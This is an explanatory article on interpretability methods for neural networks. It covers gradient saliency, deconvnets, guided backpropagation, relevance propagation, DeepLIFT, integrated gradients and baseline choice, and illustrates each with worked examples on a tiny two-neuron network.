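# Transparency techniques for neural networks: tracing outputs backward, inspecting neurons and finding representative inputs

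## What the techniques ask of a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the layout of that arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in it, of which there may be billions. Training adjusts these numbers, example after example, until the outputs mostly match the right answers. The trained network therefore contains no human-written rules for someone to read. Transparency techniques are ways to work out what a trained network computes. Some trace the computation backward from the output to the input, some examine single units inside the network, and some search for the inputs that produce the strongest response in a unit or an output.

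### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic unit is the neuron, which computes one number from several. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In image networks that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. Weights and biases stay the same from one input to the next, so only the activations vary.

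Here is a complete network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

Neuron h1 has weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Neuron h2 has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −2. The output y has weights 2 and −1 and no ReLU. The forward pass computes the output from the input. For the input (3, 1), h1 is max(0, 3 − 1) = 2, h2 is max(0, 3 + 1 − 2) = 2, and y is 2·2 − 2 = 2.

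The ReLU makes even this network hard to summarize. Without it, y would equal x1 − 3·x2 + 2 for every input, and that formula would fully explain the network. But because of the ReLU, the formula depends on which neurons are above zero. At (3, 1) both are, so the same formula holds. At (1, 0) only h1 is, and the formula becomes 2·x1 − 2·x2. Two neurons allow four such cases, ten allow up to 1,024, and a real network has too many to list.

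A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes. If x1 rises from 3 to 3.1, both activations rise to 2.1 and the output becomes 4.2 − 2.1 = 2.1. The output has risen by as much as x1, so the gradient of y with respect to x1 is 1 at this input. Backpropagation gets the same number without changing the input. It works backward from the output, multiplying the effects along each path and adding the results. Here the path through h1 contributes 2·1 and the path through h2 contributes −1·1, which add up to 1. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every input and every weight.

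Training uses gradients to move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. After training, researchers hold the weights fixed and use gradients to compute how the output, or the activation of an internal neuron, would change if the input changed.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values as input and gives one score per category. Most of the early work concerns convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical layer, which slides a set of learned filters over the output of the layer below, applies a ReLU and sometimes keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood. A filter is a small grid of weights that stays the same at every position, so a filter that detects vertical edges will detect them anywhere in the picture.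 The activations of one filter across all positions form a channel. Each position in a channel is strictly a separate neuron, but researchers often study the whole channel as a unit, as *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) does for most of its images.

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is the classifier that comes up most often in this literature. It won the 2014 round of the ImageNet image-recognition competition. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which has 22 layers with weights and sorts color pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The competition supplied about 1.2 million labeled photographs for training. Most of the layers are grouped into modules that run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results. The last module produces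 1,024 channels on a 7-by-7 grid. The network averages each channel to a single number and computes the 1,000 category scores as weighted sums of those averages. The winning entry combined seven versions of the network, and its five best guesses missed the right category for 6.67 percent of the test photographs. One version, run once per picture, missed it for 10.07 percent.

InceptionV1 matters here because people have studied its internals so closely, though later classifiers perform much better. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm a network runs from its weights, began as a project to reverse engineer this one model, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls InceptionV1 the early field's "model organism", like the fruit fly in genetics.

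A category's raw score is its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Two categories with logits 2 and 0 get 88 and 12 percent. If the second logit drops to −2, the first category rises to 98 percent, although its own logit has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits instead of probabilities because they wanted to see what counted toward a category, not what counted against its rivals. The output y of the small network corresponds to one logit.

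### Language models

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Current models are nearly all transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and then updates that list layer by layer. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step for one token as

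new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

and the running total is the residual stream.

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*: a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Certain attention units match the second "Aunt" with the first and bring forward the word that followed it, "Sally". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately and has the same structure as the small network above. Its hidden units compute weighted sums of the residual stream, and a second set of weights determines what each unit adds to the stream. These hidden units are the neurons of a language model. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

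Neurons in recent models are a little more complicated than a ReLU. Each computes two weighted sums, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth relative of the ReLU, and multiplies the two results. The activation is still a single number, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. But the number can now be negative, and it can be positive either because both sums are positive or because both are negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four possible sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions, which a plain distinction between "on" and "off" misses.

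After the last layer, the model computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final state by that token's column of weights. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The final state is a sum, so each logit is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to split a logit into shares for each attention block, each MLP layer and the original embedding. Each share includes only what that part adds directly. An early layer also changes what later layers compute, and that influence is counted in the later layers' shares.

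### Three different questions

We can ask which part of an input produced a trained network's output. For example, when the small network gives 2 for (3, 1), how much of the 2 comes from the 3, and how much from the 1? The answer is an attribution, a score for each part of the input. For a photograph, researchers usually draw the attribution as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

Another question is what a neuron responds to and what it contributes. In this network, both can be read directly from the weights. Neuron h1 responds when x1 exceeds x2, and each unit of its activation adds 2 to the output. Neuron h2 responds when the inputs sum to more than 2, and each unit of its activation subtracts 1 from the output. In the tenth layer of InceptionV1, a neuron's role can't be read from its weights this way, because they connect it to other neurons whose roles are also unknown.

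One can also look for the clearest cases of a pattern, which are the inputs that give a neuron or the output its highest value. Suppose that x1 and x2 must each lie between 0 and 3, as a pixel's brightness lies between black and white. The output y is then highest at (3, 0), where it is 5, and h2 is highest at (3, 3), where it is 4. Without these limits, y would keep growing as x1 grows, and there would be no clearest case to find. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) searched only among inputs of a fixed overall size for the same reason in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*.

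Four inputs to the small network show why an answer to one of these questions can't be used as an answer to another, although the two are easy to confuse.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The network computes the same output for the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 0) in different ways. Because h2 is zero for (1, 0), a perfect explanation of that result would leave h2 out. Someone who had only that explanation would not learn what h2 does or that it matters.

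At (3, 1) the two neurons have the same activation, yet h1 adds 4 to the output and h2 subtracts 2, so a neuron's activation alone doesn't determine its effect on the output. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar mismatch in photographs. They slid a grey square across each picture and, at every position, recorded the probability of the correct category and the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. In a photograph of a car, that channel responded to the writing on the car, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the channel responded to people's faces and the answer depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the mismatch to the classifier's use of many channels at once. They show only three pictures from this test, enough to establish that the channel and the answer can depend on different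 parts of a picture, but not how often this happens.

The input that gives the highest output is no substitute for an attribution either. Knowing that this input is (3, 0) does not help explain the −2 for (1, 3), all of which comes from h2. Simonyan and colleagues make the same distinction between their two methods, since a saliency map belongs to a particular photograph and the image they synthesize for a category does not. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) states outright that synthesized images of this kind cannot explain a network's response to an individual picture. Different computations can also share the same top input. Within the limits above, (3, 0) is the top input for both h1 and y, although only y depends on the sum of the inputs.

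### Finished models and simple ones

Sawant and Krejčí use the common term "post-hoc" for methods that explain a model after its training. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. The simplest example is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In the formula x1 − 3·x2 + 2, a change in x2 changes the output three times as much as an equal change in x1, in the opposite direction, for every input. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot be wrong about it. A heat map or a description of a neuron is separate from the network and can look convincing while misdescribing what the network computes. Faithfulness is how well the two match, and much of the research on these techniques consists of attempts to measure it.

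People accept this risk because readable models cannot do the same tasks. No linear function of raw pixels comes close to InceptionV1's accuracy at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and linear models cannot write essays. LIME, a method that Sawant and Krejčí describe, is one compromise. It makes many small changes to one input, observes the outputs and fits a linear model to the network's behavior around that input. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it also reveals nothing about them.

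Techniques that follow gradients or examine neurons need access to the network's internals. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that researchers in this line of work usually assume access to the network's weights and layout. Anyone can inspect a model this way if its weights are published, but if a commercial model's weights are secret, only the developer and those it gives access can do so.

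### Where the methods came from

The search for what excites a single unit began in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen and colleagues present the work on artificial neurons as a continuation of that experiment. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization, which starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step to raise one neuron's activation. Their networks were small and trained without labels on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Researchers then turned to large classifiers of photographs. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus, at New York University, published a way to project a chosen activation back to the pixels through a reversed copy of the network. A month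 later Simonyan and colleagues, at Oxford, synthesized images for whole ImageNet categories and computed saliency maps from the gradient of a category's score, with one backward pass per map. They also found that their backward pass and the reversed network perform the same or nearly the same computation everywhere except at the ReLU.

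## Tracing an output back to its input

The simplest way to trace an output back to its input is to compute the output's gradient with respect to the input. Simonyan and colleagues justified this by comparison with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Close to any one photograph, a deep classifier behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the category's score. These weights vary from photograph to photograph.

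To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues ignored the sign of the gradient and used the largest of each pixel's three color values. They then tested whether the maps could locate objects. A segmentation program took the most salient 5 percent of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30 percent as samples of the background, and separated the two by color. This procedure, which used a network trained only on category labels, had an error rate of 46.4 percent in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. The winning system, which was trained to locate objects, had an error rate of 29.9 percent.

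### What passes through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus built their reversed network, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, to trace any internal activation, not just a category score. It keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero and works down to the pixels layer by layer. Where the classifier kept only the largest value in a small neighborhood, the deconvnet puts the signal back at that value's position, which the forward pass recorded in a "switch". It then applies a ReLU, because the activations it is reconstructing can never be negative, followed by the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet traced the response to the grass in the background.

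In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) applied the deconvnet to an ImageNet classifier they had trained without pooling. This left the deconvnet with no switches, and it produced no recognizable structure for the higher layers. They attribute this to high-layer neurons responding to many different pictures, which leaves no single pattern to reconstruct unless the reconstruction is tied to one photograph. Their alternative, guided backpropagation, uses the ReLUs to tie the reconstruction to the photograph.

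The gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all pass signals back through filters and pooling in the same way, and differ only at the ReLU. Let z be a neuron's weighted sum in the forward pass and s the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass.

| Method | The signal passes the ReLU if | Result at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | (−1, −1) |
| Deconvnet | s > 0 | (2, −2) |
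| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and s > 0 | (0, 0) |

The results in the last column come from the small network with h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2) and y = 2·h1 − h2. At (1, 3), the weighted sum is −2 for h1 and 2 for h2. A signal of 1 sent back from y reaches h1 as 2 and h2 as −1. The gradient blocks h1, which is off, and sends −1 through h2 to both inputs. The deconvnet blocks h2, where the signal is negative, and sends the 2 at h1 back as 2 to x1 and −2 to x2. Guided backpropagation blocks both neurons.

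Of these results, only the gradient describes what the network does near this input. If either input rises by 0.1, the output falls by 0.1. The deconvnet's result comes from a neuron that contributes nothing here, and because the small network has no pooling, the deconvnet gives (2, −2) for every input. Guided backpropagation leaves the map blank although the output of −2 depends on both inputs. Springenberg and colleagues discarded negative signals on purpose, since these belong to neurons that lower the activation being studied. As a result, the map can omit evidence against the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan constructed a network in which one input lowers the output, but both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give that input a score of zero whatever its value.

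Guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures. Springenberg and colleagues compared all three methods on their own classifier, after adding pooling so that the deconvnet would have switches, and checked the result on another classifier that was built with pooling. The pictures from guided backpropagation looked cleaner than the deconvnet's on both classifiers, though they judged only by eye.

### Less noise and coarser maps

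Gradient maps of photographs are often speckled, partly because the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off. In the small network, both neurons are exactly at their thresholds when the input is (1, 1). After a tiny step away from that point, the gradient is (0, 0), (2, −2), (−1, −1) or (1, −3), depending on the step's direction. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradients computed at many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Noise spread evenly in all directions around (1, 1) makes the four cases equally likely, so the average approaches (0.5, −1.5).

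Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2016) traces a category's score back to a late convolutional layer rather than all the way to the pixels. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's channels and averages it over all positions, which gives one weight per channel. At each position, it then computes the weighted sum of the channels' activations and sets negative results to zero. Researchers usually choose the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between recognizable content and spatial detail, according to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021). In InceptionV1, each cell of the resulting 7-by-7 map covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The Grad-CAM weights for this layer equal the network's final-layer weights for the category, up to a constant factor, because the network applies those final-layer weights directly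 to the channel averages.

For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the coarse map by a guided backpropagation map. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) objects that the product inherits the limits of guided backpropagation, including the loss of negative evidence.

### Where the gradient is zero

A gradient can be zero at an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

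f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. It may happen in a classifier when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for a category, because a little more or less evidence doesn't change the score.

Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two inputs, where the output reaches its limit of 1 when the inputs add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each. Removing either input doesn't change the output either, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. Methods that cover up one part of a picture at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square, can therefore miss the same evidence as the gradient.

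Near a threshold, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the explanation. For example, a single ReLU with a bias of −10 has an output and a gradient of zero when the input is just under 10, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score of zero. When the input is 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.1. The bias accounts for the other −10.

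### Relevance propagation

A gradient measures how a small change in an input would affect the score, not how much of the score came from that input. In a linear model, each input's share of the score is its weight times its value. The same method for a deep network multiplies each input by its gradient. At (3, 1), the gradient of the small network is (1, −3), so the shares are 3 and −3. They add up to 0, although the output is 2. The remaining 2 comes from the bias of h2, which is −2 and reaches the output with a weight of −1.

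Another approach is to divide the score itself on the way back. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score as the total relevance. They hand it down from each layer to the one below under a conservation rule, by which the relevance in every layer must add up to the output:

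f(x) = sum of relevance in the last layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide relevance among neurons. Bach and colleagues show this with a bad rule that obeys conservation but divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the small network at (3, 1), h1 adds 4 to the output and h2 subtracts 2, but this rule would assign 1.33 to h1 and 0.67 to h2, as if both had supported the output.

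The basic rule keeps the signs. Let z(i, j) be the activation of neuron i times its weight to neuron j, and let z(j) be the complete weighted sum at j, with the bias. Neuron i then receives from neuron j

R(i ← j) = R(j) · z(i, j) / z(j)

and the relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from all neurons above it. At (3, 1) the output of 2 splits into 4 for h1 and −2 for h2. The weighted sum of h1 is 3 − 1 = 2, so x1 receives 3/2 of 4, which is 6, and x2 receives −1/2 of 4, which is −2. The weighted sum of h2 is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so x1 receives −3, x2 receives −1 and the bias receives 2. The totals are 3 for x1, −3 for x2 and 2 for the bias, the same as gradient times input.

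Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just a Black Box* that each input's relevance equals its value times the gradient, provided that the activation functions are piecewise linear, as the ReLU is, and the denominators include the biases. When a ReLU neuron is on, its activation equals its weighted sum. Its relevance contains that activation as a factor, and the next step down divides by the weighted sum, so the two cancel at every layer. This leaves each input's value times the product of the weights along each active path to the output, added over all paths. That sum of products is the gradient. A neuron that is off receives no relevance and also blocks the gradient.

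So in a ReLU network the basic rule misses the same contributions as the gradient. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example of saturation, it assigns the whole output of 1 at x = 2 to the bias and nothing to x, although they count relevance propagation among the methods that avoid saturation. The commonly used variants behave differently.

When positive and negative contributions to a neuron almost cancel, the denominator is close to zero, and the shares can be many times larger than the relevance to be divided. In one variant, Bach and colleagues limit this by adding a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the weighted sum. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives this ε rule from a first-order expansion of each neuron around an input of zero. The added ε absorbs some relevance. At (3, 1) all three weighted sums in the small network equal 2, so an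 ε of 2 would halve the relevance at each of the two layers and shrink the scores from (3, −3) to (0.75, −0.75). In practice ε is usually much smaller than the typical weighted sum, so the result stays close to gradient times input.

A further variant, the αβ rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i ← j) = R(j) · (α · z⁺(i, j) / z⁺(j) + β · z⁻(i, j) / z⁻(j))

Here z⁺ stands for the positive contributions, z⁻ for the negative ones, and α and β add up to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. Suppose the basic rule has already assigned 4 to h1 and −2 to h2, and the αβ rule is applied to the first layer with these values. Only x1 contributes positively to h1, so it receives all 4. Both inputs contribute positively to h2, in the ratio 3 to 1, so x1 receives −1.5 and x2 receives −0.5. The totals are 2.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, whose total is negative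 because h2 passed down negative relevance. With α = 2 and β = −1, the same calculation gives 5 for x1, −5 for x2 and 2 for the bias.

The γ rule, as Lee and Millan Arias describe it, leaves negative weights unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 1 + γ. It is the same as the basic rule when γ = 0, and for positive inputs it approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

Researchers often mix rules in one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes heat maps for tissue images, made by applying the ε rule to the classifiers' final layer and the αβ rule to their convolutional layers. The positive-only rule is appealing because it produces less noisy maps. Its shares are never larger than the relevance being divided, and *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022)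 credits this kind of normalization with making the rule resistant to the erratic gradients of very deep networks.

Someone must choose a rule for each kind of layer, and the choice changes the map. New designs, such as the attention layers of transformers, need their own rules. Lee and Millan Arias defined rules for elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. Their 47 rules covered 99.92 percent of the 31,465 operations in 15 models of different designs.

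### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which explains the change in a network's output between a baseline input and the actual input, rather than the total output. The user chooses the baseline, called the reference. DeepLIFT then gives each input feature a score for its share of the change, and the scores must add up to the whole change.

The method runs both inputs through the network and records every activation. For each neuron it computes a multiplier, the change in activation divided by the change in weighted sum. It then passes the multipliers backward as backpropagation passes gradients. With (0, 0) as the baseline and (3, 1) as the input, the weighted sum of h2 rises from −2 to 2 while its activation rises from 0 to 2. Its multiplier is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, whereas the gradient would be 1. The multiplier of h1 is 2/2 = 1. For x1, the paths through the two neurons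 give 2·1 − 1·0.5 = 1.5, and for x2 they give −2·1 − 1·0.5 = −2.5. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 3 and 1, gives 4.5 and −2.5, which add up to 2, the full change in output. The bias gets no share of the change because it is the same in both runs.

This version, the Rescale rule, also handles saturation. In the example with f(x), the weighted sum falls from 1 to −1 and the activation from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is again 0.5, and x receives the full change of 1. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, an input of 10.1 gets a score of 0.1, and the score doesn't jump at the threshold.

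The Rescale rule still fails when two inputs work only together. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as

min(x1, x2) = x1 − max(0, x1 − x2)

When a network computes the minimum of two inputs and the baseline is zero, the Rescale rule assigns the entire output to the smaller input and nothing to the other, although setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. Gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation do the same. Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule to fix this. It measures the effect of a neuron's positive contributions before and after adding the negative ones, averages the two results, and does the reverse for the negative contributions. Each input to the minimum then receives half of the output. At (3, 1), the small network's scores become 3.5 and −1.5.

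Shrikumar and colleagues tested attribution methods on simulated DNA, where the right answer was known. They inserted two short patterns, the binding sites of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1, into random sequences of 200 letters and trained a network on three tasks, one of which was to recognize sequences that contained both. For that task, RevealCancel gave every clear TAL1 pattern a positive score, while gradient times input, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients sometimes did not. RevealCancel worked best when applied to the last hidden layer, with the Rescale rule applied to the convolutional layers, because RevealCancel can pick up noise from neurons that stay off.

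Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the methods on handwritten digits. They used the scores to choose at most 157 of the 784 pixels to erase, aiming to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. RevealCancel changed the classifier's output the most. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to them that saturation and thresholds rarely matter for such simple pictures. Both experiments used small networks, and the inventors of the method ran them. Still, the DNA result is good evidence about inputs that matter only in combination, since the simulation had exactly this structure.

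The scores also depend on whether these methods divide the probability or the logit, the value before the final sigmoid or softmax. Suppose a network applies a sigmoid to the logit x1 + x2, and the baseline (0, 0) gives a probability of 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 0, x1 receives the whole rise of about 0.5. With 100 and 100, each input receives about 0.25, although x1 still contributes 100 to the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore divide the logit. Since softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, they also subtract an input's average contribution across all categories from its contribution to each one, so an input that raises every logit equally gets a score of zero.

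### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the zero-gradient problem by looking at gradients along a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over this line and multiplies it by the change in each input:

score of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The expression in brackets goes from the baseline when α is 0 to the actual input when α is 1. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the points in between are darkened copies of the photograph.

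In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. For the small network, four steps from (0, 0) to (3, 1) are enough. At (0.75, 0.25) and (1.5, 0.5), only h1 is above zero, and the gradient is (2, −2). At (2.25, 0.75) and (3, 1), both neurons are above zero, and the gradient is (1, −3). The average gradient is (1.5, −2.5), and multiplying it by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives scores of 4.5 and −2.5. Real networks need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The scores should add up to the difference between the two outputs, so a user can check whether there were enough steps.

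Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule agree here because the small network has only one hidden layer. Along a straight path, the weighted sum of each neuron in that layer changes at a steady rate, so the average slope of its ReLU equals the change in activation divided by the change in weighted sum. With more layers the two methods can part ways. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

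f = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

g = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The Rescale rule gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a defect because they want attribution methods to satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. Gradients satisfy it because the intermediate steps drop out under the chain rule. No such rule holds in general for the larger steps that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation use. Two networks with the same outputs should get the same attributions if the goal is to learn how the output depends on the input, but different attributions may be reasonable if the goal is to learn how each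 network arrives at its output.

Implementation invariance is one of several axioms by which Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method. They relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test picture. For example, if someone deletes the pixels with the highest scores and the classifier's output drops, the pixels may have been important, or the damaged picture may be unlike anything in the training data.

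Their other main axiom is sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must have a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this axiom in the saturation example. Completeness is stronger and requires the scores to add up to the difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that an input with no influence on the output get a score of zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their scores.

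Many paths from baseline to input satisfy all of these axioms. A further condition, symmetry, is meant to single out the straight line. It requires that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. The mathematics comes from economics, where the same formula divides the cost of a shared project among its participants. The original claims that these axioms leave only one possible method were too strong. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others had found counterexamples, and gives four new sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. One set replaces the symmetry condition with a stronger one, symmetric monotonicity. Integrated gradients therefore has a firm basis for anyone who accepts the axioms, but they are open to dispute.

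Because the scores add up, they can be used to explain a prediction. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 percent of one molecule's score and all other pairs contributed −3 percent. In a related network, atoms with different neighbors kept getting identical scores, which led the researchers to discover that the network's design didn't properly combine information about atoms and pairs.

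### Why the results differ

With a zero baseline, each of these methods assigns h1 a contribution of 4 and h2 a contribution of −2 to the small network's output at (3, 1). They differ only in how they divide these two amounts between the inputs.

| Method | Shares of h1's 4 (x1, x2) | Shares of h2's −2 (x1, x2) | Total (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, basic relevance rule | 6, −2 | −3, −1 (bias: 2) | 3, −3 (bias: 2) |
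| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with Rescale | 6, −2 | −1.5, −0.5 | 4.5, −2.5 |
| Positive-only relevance rule in the first layer | 4, 0 | −1.5, −0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| Shapley values, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 5, −1 | −1.5, −0.5 | 3.5, −1.5 |

For h2, the methods differ only in how they handle the bias. Gradient times input and the basic relevance rule give the bias its own share, while the other methods divide the whole −2 between the inputs in the ratio 3 to 1.

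The disagreement about h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) is harder to settle, since x2 affects h1 only by canceling part of x1. If x1 is 3, including x2 lowers h1 from 3 to 2 and the output by 2. If x1 is 0, h1 is zero with or without x2. These two cases match the shares of −2 and 0 in the table, and −1 is their average. No measurement of the network could show which share is correct, because the three come from different comparisons.

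Shapley values, an idea from game theory, are calculated by switching the inputs from the baseline to their actual values one at a time, recording each change in output and averaging over every possible order. This spreads credit more evenly when inputs depend on each other. For the minimum of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the whole output to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection is that Shapley values take a lot of computation. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

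### The choice of baseline

The results also change with the baseline. Suppose again that x1 and x2 are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 3 for white. For the same input (3, 1), integrated gradients then gives:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), black | 0 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| (1, 1), dark grey | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 3), white | −4 | 0 | 6 |

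At this input, a brighter x2 lowers the output. The score for x2 is therefore negative with a black baseline, because x2 is brighter than black, and positive with a white baseline, because x2 is darker than white. A pixel that matches the baseline scores zero however much the classifier depends on it, so a black baseline can hide the importance of black objects.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. This doesn't determine which baseline to use, since black and dark grey in the table both have an output of zero but give different scores. They also say that the baseline should contain no signal. Otherwise one could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero and use it as the baseline for an elephant, and traces of the microscope would show up in the explanation.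 A black image and an image of random noise both meet this condition. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly. For text they use an embedding of all zeros. No word has that embedding, but they observe that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for a word that doesn't matter.

Gradient times input has no explicit baseline, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly uses zero. The meaning of zero depends on how the input is preprocessed. Many image classifiers, including the one Zeiler and Fergus trained, subtract the average training image from each input, so a zero input represents that average image rather than a black one.

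One response is to use many baselines and average the scores. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two methods that do this. Expected gradients extends integrated gradients, and DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT. The averaged scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines. For the small network, averaging over a black and a white baseline gives scores of 2.25 and 1.75, which add up to 4, the difference between the output of 2 and the average baseline output of −2. Averaging removes the dependence on any single baseline, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines.

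The choice of baseline also matters inside language models. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients separately to the attention and MLP parts of each layer in the 2018 language model BERT, then compared the combined result with an attribution for the whole layer. The attention baseline strongly affected how well the two agreed, but the MLP baseline had little effect.

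Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they chose black, the background color. For DNA, an input of zeros would not correspond to any sequence, so they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence being studied. Shuffling changes only the order of the letters, so the scores show what the order contributes.

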